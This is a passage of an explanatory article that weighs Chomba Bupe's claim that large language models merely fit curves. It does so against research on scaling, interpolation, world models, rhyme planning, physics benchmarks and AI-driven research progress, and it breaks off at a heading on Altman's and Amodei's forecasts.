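# Chomba Bupe on AGI forecasts and existential risk from AI

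## Who Chomba Bupe is and what they have said in public

Chomba Bupe is a tech entrepreneur who writes on X (formerly Twitter) about the limits of machine learning. Bupe describes their field as "machine intelligence", and in a thread of 1 January 2025 they said they came to machine learning from engineering. Most of their public writing is technical criticism of the companies that build large AI models. In Bupe's view, these models fit curves to data and interpolate between their training examples, which is different from intelligence.

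François Chollet, the researcher who created the Keras programming library, made much the same point as Bupe in a post that Willison (2024) republished on 10 February 2024. Chollet called large language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and said they work by memorization and interpolation. He also granted that such a curve can be tremendously useful for automating a known task, provided the task resembles the training data. Someone can therefore hold this view and still expect the technology to matter a great deal commercially.

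The view is relevant to two larger public debates, one about how soon AI will match humans and the other about whether it could destroy them. A few terms common to both debates need explaining first.

### The terms

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Training starts with the parameters set more or less at random. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. This is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount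 of text. Afterwards, developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, more data and more parameters. Its appeal to AI companies is that the improvement is fairly predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the average penalty L with the formula

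L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large the model grows, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B and the two exponents are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. They put α at about 0.34, so doubling the parameters shrinks the middle term by about a fifth. The returns diminish, but they keep coming. What the formula predicts is error at guessing text. It contains no term for intelligence, and whether the one brings the other is most of what Bupe and the companies disagree about.

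Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, loosely defined it as "human-or-better intelligence" and reported that leaders of major AI companies were describing it as imminent, while many researchers in the field saw such claims as marketing. Because definitions are loose and vary by speaker, two people who name different years for AGI may not be forecasting the same event.

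Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. P2P Foundation's *Existential Risk from Artificial General Intelligence*, quoting Wikipedia, gives the usual argument for counting AI among such risks. Humans dominate other species because the human brain has capabilities that other animals lack. If AI came to surpass people in general intelligence, people might find it difficult or impossible to control, and their fate could then depend on the AI much as the mountain gorilla's depends on human goodwill. Bupe's technical case, if it is right, bears only on whether AI will surpass people in general intelligence.

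### Sora, February 2024

Thread Reader, a service that turns X threads into single web pages, has the openings of about two dozen of Bupe's threads. The earliest group, from 15 to 18 February 2024, is about Sora, a model that generates video from a written description. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced Sora on 15 February.

In its technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI argued that scaling up video generation models was a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. As evidence, it noted that objects in Sora's clips kept their shape as the camera moved around them, and often persisted while hidden from view. Nobody had built rules about space or objects into the model, and OpenAI attributed these properties to scale alone. It also acknowledged that Sora got some basic physics wrong, such as how glass shatters.

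Bupe objected to Sora being presented as a step towards a world simulator. Others were also divided over Sora that week. Jim Fan, a research scientist at Nvidia, called it a "data-driven physics engine" and said it had learned a kind of intuitive physics. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, denied that such output meant the models understood the physical world.

The simulator inside a video game stores the position and speed of a ball and computes the next position from a rule, so changing the gravity changes how the ball falls. No programmer wrote such a rule for Sora. It learns during training to remove visual noise added to videos, and it makes new videos by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Fan's side holds that a network can become good at this only by acquiring something equivalent to the rule. The sceptics answer that it can do fairly well by reproducing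 how falling balls usually look. Both sides would expect a convincing clip of a falling ball, so clips of familiar events are weak evidence for either.

OpenAI again used the language of simulation in September 2025 to describe Sora 2, the successor model. It wrote that earlier video models would distort reality to carry out a prompt. For example, if a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might teleport to the hoop. In Sora 2, the ball rebounds off the backboard. OpenAI said the new model was better at obeying the laws of physics, "though still imperfect", and argued that a useful simulator must be able to model failure as well as success.

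That is an improvement, and it counts against anyone who expected video models to stay at the level of early 2024. It does less to answer Bupe's objection, because footage of basketballs bouncing off backboards is plentiful and a model could get the rebound right by having trained on similar clips. A harder test would use a situation that almost no one has filmed, such as the same shot under lunar gravity, and check the ball's path against a calculation.

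In posts from those four days, Bupe also raised the question of consent for Sora's training data. OpenAI's technical report did not list the videos used to train the model. A month later Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had used publicly available and licensed material, but said she was unsure whether that included YouTube videos. Her answer did little to resolve the question of consent, because a video can be publicly available without its maker having agreed to this use.

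This complaint is independent of the one about simulation. Even if Sora were a superb model of physics, the company could still owe something to the people whose work Sora learned from. But the two complaints are related, because people who attribute more of a model's ability to its examples will tend to give more credit to whoever made them.

### Scaling and "emergent properties"

On 2 March 2024, two weeks after the Sora posts, Bupe criticized AI companies' hope of solving intelligence by enlarging neural networks. This is the broadest and most consequential of their dated claims. If enlarging networks is enough, progress towards AGI depends largely on money, chips and electricity, and forecasters can try to predict it from spending plans. But those plans are little help in predicting the date if AGI also requires an undiscovered idea, because nobody can schedule its discovery.

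A position between these is possible, because companies do more than make models larger. They also change how they train models and give them tools and time to work through a problem. Evidence that size alone has limits would therefore count against the hope Bupe described in March 2024, but it would leave open how far companies can get by other means.

In a thread on 28 September 2025, Bupe attributed the "emergent properties" of AI models to data curation, the work people do in choosing, cleaning and adding to the training examples. Researchers use "emergent properties" for abilities that larger models have and smaller models of the same kind lack, particularly when nobody trained for them on purpose. Enthusiasts take such abilities as a sign that even larger models will bring more surprises. On Bupe's account, a model that appears to have picked up a skill by itself had seen the skill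 demonstrated many times in its training data.

One can partly check this claim by keeping the data the same and changing only the size of the model. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had done something close to this years earlier. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they trained eight models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and gave them arithmetic problems. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions. The largest, GPT-3, with 175 billion, solved every two-digit addition and about 80% of three-digit ones. Curation cannot explain that gap, since both models were trained on the same text.

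A weaker version of Bupe's explanation still holds, which is that data can be necessary for an ability without being its whole cause. Sums are all over the internet, and a model trained without any would presumably not have learned to add at any size. The weaker claim also seems more plausible for recent models than for GPT-3, because developers now put great effort into assembling worked solutions and practice problems, and an outsider who sees a new skill appear usually cannot know what was in the training set.

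Bupe has also joined the dispute over whether language models plan their rhymes in advance. The answer depends on experimental evidence about what happens inside a model as it writes.

### What Bupe has not said, as far as anyone can tell

The thread openings on Thread Reader don't name Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, or Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They also don't give a date for AGI or discuss human extinction. No dated post, essay, Quora answer or press quotation has turned up elsewhere in which Bupe does any of these things. Bupe may well have views on all of these subjects, but there is no sound basis for attributing to Bupe a forecast, a probability of catastrophe, or an opinion of either man's honesty.

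One can't safely infer Bupe's views on AI risk from the technical posts. Someone who thinks LLMs are curve fitting might conclude that talk of extinction is fantasy, or might still worry about whatever method comes next or about the harm that governments and companies can do with systems that are not intelligent.

The collection has other limits. Writers on X put the boldest version of a claim in a thread's opening, and any qualifications tend to come further down. Thread Reader generally copies a thread when a reader asks it to, so the two dozen threads are ones that caught someone's attention. The collection leaves out single posts and replies to other people, and Bupe may have answered a question about Altman in one of those replies.

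The copies also stop in January 2026, so they would not include any reply by Bupe to Altman's remark that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) dates to 25 July 2026. They would also miss any change of mind about scaling over a year in which the models changed a great deal.

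## The argument that curve fitting is not intelligence

On 12 January 2026 Bupe argued that filling the gaps between known examples is not intelligence. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many functions. (A function here is a rule that gives one output for each input.)
2. To pick one, a learner must assume something that the examples do not contain. Usually it assumes smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar outputs.
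3. A model that learns this way fills the gaps between its examples, which is interpolation.
4. Filling gaps is not intelligence.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. Suppose a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18 turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three examples, and as many of them turn 0 into 9 as into 0. One that gives 9 is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. The product is zero when x is 4, 8 or 11, so the examples cannot rule this function out.

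Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. No learner does better than guessing on inputs it has not seen when its performance is averaged over every possible function. So Bupe is right that the examples alone never determine the answer.

But people need assumptions too. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function, that survive a day only if their function gives the right answer to that day's question. If the starting population contains every function in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution therefore needed a starting population that favoured some functions over others, and it had one because simple mechanisms arise more often in nature than complicated ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly argues that people have to rely on general assumptions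 about the world in everyday life, and that these usually work. So needing assumptions doesn't distinguish curve fitting from intelligence, though some assumptions are much better than others.

Smoothness is a fairly weak assumption. The function that tells whether a number is even or odd is about as far from smooth as a function can be, since the answer flips at every step. Yet a very short program gets it right for every number. A learner that assumed smoothness would fail at this, but one that favoured short programs could learn the rule from a handful of examples and apply it to numbers in the trillions.

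There is some evidence that neural networks favour short programs. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, found that GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and that larger versions did so more strongly. Untrained language models with random parameters also assigned higher probability to the simpler sequences. The researchers also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into the shape of images. Networks designed for photographs still learned from them, although the data had no spatial structure.

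Most real data also has short descriptions, unlike the patternless functions that dominate the no-free-lunch average. Goldblum and colleagues think this is why one kind of network can do so many jobs. It is still unclear how far the tendency goes, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that it extends to short programs in general. But "usually smoothness" may understate the assumptions built into a network, and a learner with a better assumption might do more than fill gaps.

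### The lookup table

Bupe's picture of a network as a gap-filler draws on the universal approximation theorem, which they explained on 24 April 2024 by sketching a proof based on a lookup table. The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, a row of simple units between the input and the output. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, however small, some network of this kind matches the function to within that margin everywhere in the region, though it may need an enormous number of units.

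The function f(x) = x² between 0 and 1 illustrates the proof idea. Suppose a table divides this range into 10 equal bins and stores the value of x² at each bin's midpoint. The first entry is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the last is 0.95² = 0.9025. The estimate of x² for a new x is the entry for its bin. The error is largest at x = 1, where the table gives 0.9025 instead of 1, a difference of 0.0975. With 100 bins the largest error falls to about 0.01, and more bins can make it as small as anyone likes.

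A network can reproduce this table with units that switch from 0 to 1 when x passes a threshold, and it needs nine of them for 10 bins. The output starts at 0.0025, then rises by 0.02 when x passes 0.1, by 0.04 when x passes 0.2, and so on, until a final rise of 0.18 when x passes 0.9.

At x = 2, the true value is 4, but the best the table can do is return its last entry. The error is 3.0975 with 10 bins and about 3.01 with 100. Using ten times as many bins barely reduces the error because none of them covers x = 2.

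In the same thread, Bupe quoted a statement from Wikipedia's article on the theorem that the approximated functions "do not extrapolate outside of the region". WordDisk's *Universal approximation theorem*, a copy of the article from around that time, includes a clause that Bupe replaced with an ellipsis, "the proofs do not apply outside of the region". This weaker claim is the correct one, because a proof that covers only the range from 0 to 1 does not establish what a network does at 2.

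A network's behavior outside the range of its training data depends on how it is built. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks made of ReLU units, a very common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Outside the training range, the outputs of these networks almost immediately settled into straight lines. For x², the tangent at x = 1 reaches 3 at x = 2, where the correct value is 4. That is closer than the table gets, but the error keeps growing as x increases.

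If the true function is a straight line, however, the same extrapolation is correct. Xu and colleagues proved that under idealized conditions a ReLU network learns such a function everywhere, provided the training examples cover every direction. They also tried units that square their input. A two-layer network of these units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers of x. So a network can get x = 2 right if its builders include the right kind of unit. Bupe could fairly reply that the builders then did the hard part, and Xu and colleagues say that finding the right kind takes knowledge of the task or an extensive search.

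The theorem is a poor guide to real networks for other reasons too. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even histograms, which are little more than lookup tables, are universal approximators, so universal approximation can't explain why neural networks work better. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, finding them is NP-hard in general, even for a single ReLU unit, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

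A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a table with 10 bins for each pixel would need 10^784 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Networks read such digits accurately with a tiny fraction as many parameters, so they must be using regularities that the table doesn't use. The lookup table therefore doesn't describe what training produces, though it is a good way to prove the theorem.

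### Whether models interpolate at all

"Between the examples" has an obvious meaning when there is one input variable, but it needs a definition when there are hundreds. The usual definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the examples. For pins on a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new data point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

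Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that by this definition models hardly ever interpolate. If there are 100 examples, for instance, each with 784 unrelated measurements, a new one has a 2 in 101 chance of being the highest or lowest so far on any single measurement. Being highest or lowest on just one puts it outside the hull. The chance that this happens on none of the 784 is about one in six million.

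More data helps little. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, new points tend to fall outside the convex hull of the examples unless the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples.

They found the same pattern in real photographs. A trained image network summarizes each picture as 512 numbers, and the researchers kept a few of these at random. With 10 numbers per picture, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs. That share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

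This is a serious problem for describing what image models do as "interpolation", since they do well on photographs that are almost all outside the hull of the training set. But the photographs' position outside the hull doesn't prove that the models generalize well, because a network with random parameters gets nearly all of the same photographs wrong. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether data falls inside or outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will do.

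Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to defend the word "interpolation". He studied small networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, focusing on the 128 units in the last layer before the output. A second network could compress the activity of those units into 8 numbers, or even 4, without losing accuracy. Most of the new images were inside the hull in that compressed space, so whether a model interpolates depends on the space in which one measures it.

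Another of Bonnasse-Gahot's findings supports Bupe's argument better. When he used 16 numbers, about half of the new images fell inside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict a correct answer. Distance from the nearest training example was a much better predictor, and accuracy fell as that distance grew. Chollet calls this local generalization, and his textbook, Deep Learning with Python, also lists difficulty with novelty as a limit of deep learning.

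This form of Bupe's claim is stronger because it can be tested. If it is right, models should get worse as problems move away from their training examples. But the result depends on how distance is measured. Bonnasse-Gahot measured it inside the network, where training determines which inputs end up close together. In the better networks, new images were closer to familiar ones. If a network put all problems that need the same method near each other, a problem could look new to a person and still be close to known examples inside the network. Filling a gap between those examples might then be hard to distinguish from applying a general method.

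Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, describes a task that is harder than interpolation or extrapolation. Suppose all the known heights on a map lie along one straight road. Estimating the height of a point between two of them is interpolation, and estimating the height further along the road is extrapolation. Estimating the height of the land beside the road is what Ord calls hyperpolation, because the data do not vary in that direction. He suggested that the AI systems of 2024 lacked fundamental creativity largely because they were limited at hyperpolation. This is probably the best version of the worry that models only rearrange what people have already done, though AI systems have changed a great deal since he made it.

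### Solving anything and learning anything

On 20 December 2024 Bupe distinguished a machine that can solve anything from one that can learn anything. An ordinary laptop comes close to being the first kind, because with enough time and memory it can solve any problem that someone has written a program for. Nobody calls it intelligent for that, since the programmer did the thinking.

Neural networks can have the same kind of generality. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm) proves that a single fixed network that feeds its results back into itself can approximate any function a computer could calculate. But someone has to supply an encoding of the function with the input, and the network follows that encoding without learning anything.

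The distinction is sound, and it helps prevent the common mistake of assuming that a network can learn whatever it can represent. But no machine or person could meet the standard of "can learn anything" taken literally, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule it out. A fairer standard would be learning whatever people can learn, from a comparable amount of experience.

LLMs complicate the distinction because they can write programs themselves and work through problems in steps. Each piece of text an LLM writes becomes part of its input for the next piece, so it applies the same fitted function repeatedly to a growing input. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this moves transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, towards universal computation.

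A system that is reliable only close to its examples can still solve problems far from them if it can break those problems into familiar steps. The table for x² failed at x = 2, and adding bins did not help. But a child who knows the 100 products of single digits, and who can add and carry on paper, can use long multiplication to square a number of any length. The child has seen each step before, though the answer may be a number that nobody has ever written down.

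It also has to get the steps right. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step calculation has no mistakes only 37% of the time. Running code leaves the model fewer steps to get right. If it writes a one-line program to square a number, it needs to get only that line right, and the computer then squares 2 as easily as 0.5. Checking answers helps even when the model is usually wrong. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success and a reliable checker rejects the failures, 500 attempts will produce a correct answer more than 99% of the time.

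None of this guarantees success on a new problem. The model still has to find a suitable way to break the problem down, and if its chance of doing so is zero, more attempts won't help. But a theorem about a single pass through a fitted function can't show that the chance is zero.

### How much of the argument holds

Bupe is mathematically right that examples never determine a function by themselves, so every learner has to add something. The conclusion that models therefore interpolate is much less secure. If interpolating means staying inside the convex hull of the training examples, the conclusion is false in the spaces where Balestriero and colleagues measured. If it means staying close to the training examples, the conclusion has support from small image networks but needs testing on large language models.

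Whether filling gaps counts as intelligence depends partly on what the word means. If it means a particular kind of inner process, a system that fits curves may lack intelligence however well it performs. Forecasts of AGI are about performance, so Bupe's argument bears on them only with the further claim that systems built on curve fitting will keep failing at tasks people can do. Only experiments can support that claim, and the most informative ones use problems whose solutions nobody had published when the model was trained.

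## What experiments and recent results show

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

On 12 July 2025 Bupe argued that a model can predict a sequence without recovering the process that produces it. Bupe had already used planetary motion as an example on 18 February 2024, during the dispute over Sora. Astronomers could predict the motion of the planets before they knew its cause. Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be next month. Isaac Newton later identified gravity as the force responsible, and his law also explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

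Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on orbits gets from Kepler to Newton. The paper came out in the same month as Bupe's post, though it is unclear whether Bupe had read it. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

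The researchers then trained the network a little further, on the true gravitational force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and had it predict the force at the rest. A network that already represented gravity should need very few examples to do this, but this network's predictions were badly wrong. In a larger version of the test, the researchers used a program to search for a short formula that matched the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws of gravity. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

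The search program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the program did not cause the transformer's failure. The comparison model was a very crude interpolator that based each prediction on the two most similar training examples. Interpolation was enough to get gravity right once the model had the right variables, which the transformer lacked.

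An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why training a network on prediction alone may not give it an accurate model of the world. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of Othello games, and the networks' top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers further trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded the network for picking legal moves, and it had learned little about the board beyond what that required.

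Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed much of the orbit result to how Vafa's team fed positions into the network. The team cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an arbitrary starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute 1/r². Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

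With 100 past positions to work from, the new network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). When the researchers let it see only the last two positions, it encoded the force instead (about 0.999). Newton's laws need no more than two, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two points are a poor basis for drawing an ellipse, so the network presumably did better by working out a.

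This was an easier problem than the one Vafa and colleagues set. Every simulated planet circled the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the researchers knew in advance to look for force. The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured fitting an ellipse, and choosing the restriction that led the network to learn the force required some knowledge of physics.

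Bupe is right that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the underlying process. But a model trained only to predict can learn it, as Liu and colleagues' network did.

Neither network was an LLM, but Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading LLMs of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments, with an unlabelled "outcome" for 10 of them, and asked it to predict the other outcomes. The outcomes were gravitational forces, so multiplying any of them by the square of the planet's distance from the sun would have given the same number. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could surely have recited Newton's law, but they did not apply it when nobody mentioned gravity. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well out of date.

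### Rhymes chosen in advance

In March 2025 Anthropic published evidence that a language model plans its rhymes. A few days later, on 30 March, Bupe called that evidence weak. Anthropic's researchers had given Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An LLM writes one piece of text at a time, so Claude might have picked a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or it might have picked "rabbit" first and written the line to lead up to it.

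The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to particular concepts. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper on these experiments, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. That alone is weak evidence, because a network might represent a word without using it.

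The researchers changed the features and let Claude write the line again. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it". They could also insert an unrelated word. In an example from IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they inserted "green", and Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme.

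With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" rather than writing "like a starving" and getting stuck. The last word matters less than the words before it, which changed to suit the new ending, so the feature at the line break must have influenced them.

Bupe's alternative explanation involved an encoder, which turns an input into an internal summary, and a decoder, which turns the summary into output. For the couplet, this would mean that the summary of the first line already contains likely rhymes and that the second line follows from the summary. That is plausibly what happens, but it is compatible with planning. If planning means choosing a goal before taking the steps and letting it shape them, an encoder and a decoder are one way to build a planner. An explanation that conflicts with planning would be that the early "rabbit" is a by-product with no effect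 on the words in between, and the experiment counts against that.

Richer planning would include drafting several lines, comparing them and going back to fix a weak one. The experiment gives no evidence that the model does this, only that it plans a handful of words ahead. Anthropic also acknowledged that its method captures only part of the computation inside the model. Bupe's scepticism about richer planning is therefore reasonable, but he is mistaken to doubt that the model can plan a few words ahead.

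### Can models look the answers up?

On 4 February 2025 Bupe suggested that a model may score highly on tests by retrieving answers from its training data. There was good evidence for some of this at the time. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on new versions of 100 school word problems from a popular test, with different names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when only the numbers changed, which should make no difference to anyone who understands the problem. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, lowered accuracy by as much as 65%. Some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis from the total.

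Even so, the better models of 2024 solved most of the problems with altered numbers, which they could not have done by recalling stored answers. Their errors on problems with irrelevant remarks look more like the result of applying a familiar method without checking that it fits.

Three weeks after Bupe's post, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported results on 57 physics problems that did not come from public collections. The best models of the day made impressive progress on the easier problems but left most of the research-level ones unsolved. In early 2025, then, there was some evidence for the suspicion that models would falter on unfamiliar material.

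*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The answers were numbers that nobody could plausibly guess. With web search and the ability to run its own programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Without web access it got 46, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

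One of the problems asks for the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, in four-dimensional space-time. A published paper does a similar calculation in five dimensions, but copying its answer would give the wrong number. A solver has to adapt the equations, notice that they break down at certain points, work around those points and find the solution numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

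The models still rely partly on lookup, but they retrieve methods. Many of the problems depend on formulas from earlier papers, and most models did nearly as well without the web as with it. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. They also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. That fits Bupe's broader view that models depend on what people have already done, though much human research fits the same description.

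Some contributors had used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that a few answers had leaked. But several of the model's answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, and they revealed mistakes in the human solutions. If the model had copied those answers from leaked solutions, they would have contained the same mistakes.

Mathematics provides the clearest case, since nobody can look up a proof that does not exist. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no proof until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

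The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. They confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis properly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Two of those checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and found no errors.

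Claude had expert help with the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s account of months of repeated work guided by an expert, and a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So an outsider can't say exactly how much of the proof is Claude's. The same article contrasts the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Chandra and colleagues add that some people who prompted AI systems to solve open problems had no formal training in mathematics, and expert guidance can't explain those solutions.

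The models may well be recombining known steps while Lean rejects the combinations that fail, as a defender of Bupe could argue. But that is a much weaker claim than saying the models look up answers, and it does not imply that the answers must be in the training data.

### What the companies rely on

In March 2024, Bupe criticized the hope of solving intelligence by enlarging neural networks. Much of what AI companies were saying at the time fit that description, but it doesn't describe well how they have made progress since. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic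 operations to train.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that that figure includes the later stages of training. A reply there points out that "most" does not rule out the very largest models having used more.

Kaplan's article also separates two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and researchers call its average penalty the loss. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149.

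These comparisons are rough because the test settings differed, but they still support Bupe's suspicion that getting better at predicting text is not the same as getting more capable. They also count against the expectation that progress would stop when enlarging networks stopped producing worthwhile gains, since the companies found something else that worked.

Pretraining is also still improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital notes that improvement on measures of capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

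Better data may explain more of the progress in pretraining than better networks do, which would be consistent with Bupe's view that models' "emergent properties" are due to data curation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of network designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the oldest text to the newest cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 3.7 for moving from the oldest design to the newest.

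Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models. They also point out that much of the work on network design went into making huge training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not measure.

None of this means that computing power has stopped mattering. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that pays for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

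progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling the computing for experiments while labour stays the same would then speed up progress by about 37%. The exponents are rough guesses, but the model shows how a company can depend heavily on computing power without making its networks much larger. Kaplan likewise calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

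### Coming up with new ideas

If better methods drive progress, it matters whether models can produce new ideas as well as apply known ones. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents working on their own had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite their skill at calculation. A physicist must construct a theory, ask the right question about it and turn that question into something to calculate before there is an answer to check. The 50 test problems began after those stages.

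The lack of breakthroughs fits Bupe's view of models, but it is weak evidence, because agents had been able to do scientific work with little supervision for only a few months. Chandra and colleagues think agents might soon excel at independent research. AI has already had more success in mathematics, perhaps partly because it gets clearer feedback there. Lean can definitively check every step of a proof, while no program can check whether a new physical theory is worth pursuing.

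Models can also speed up research without inventing its main ideas. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the growth in computing for experiments, but that is still a large contribution.

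## AGI forecasts, extinction warnings and the charge of hype

### What Altman and Amodei have forecast

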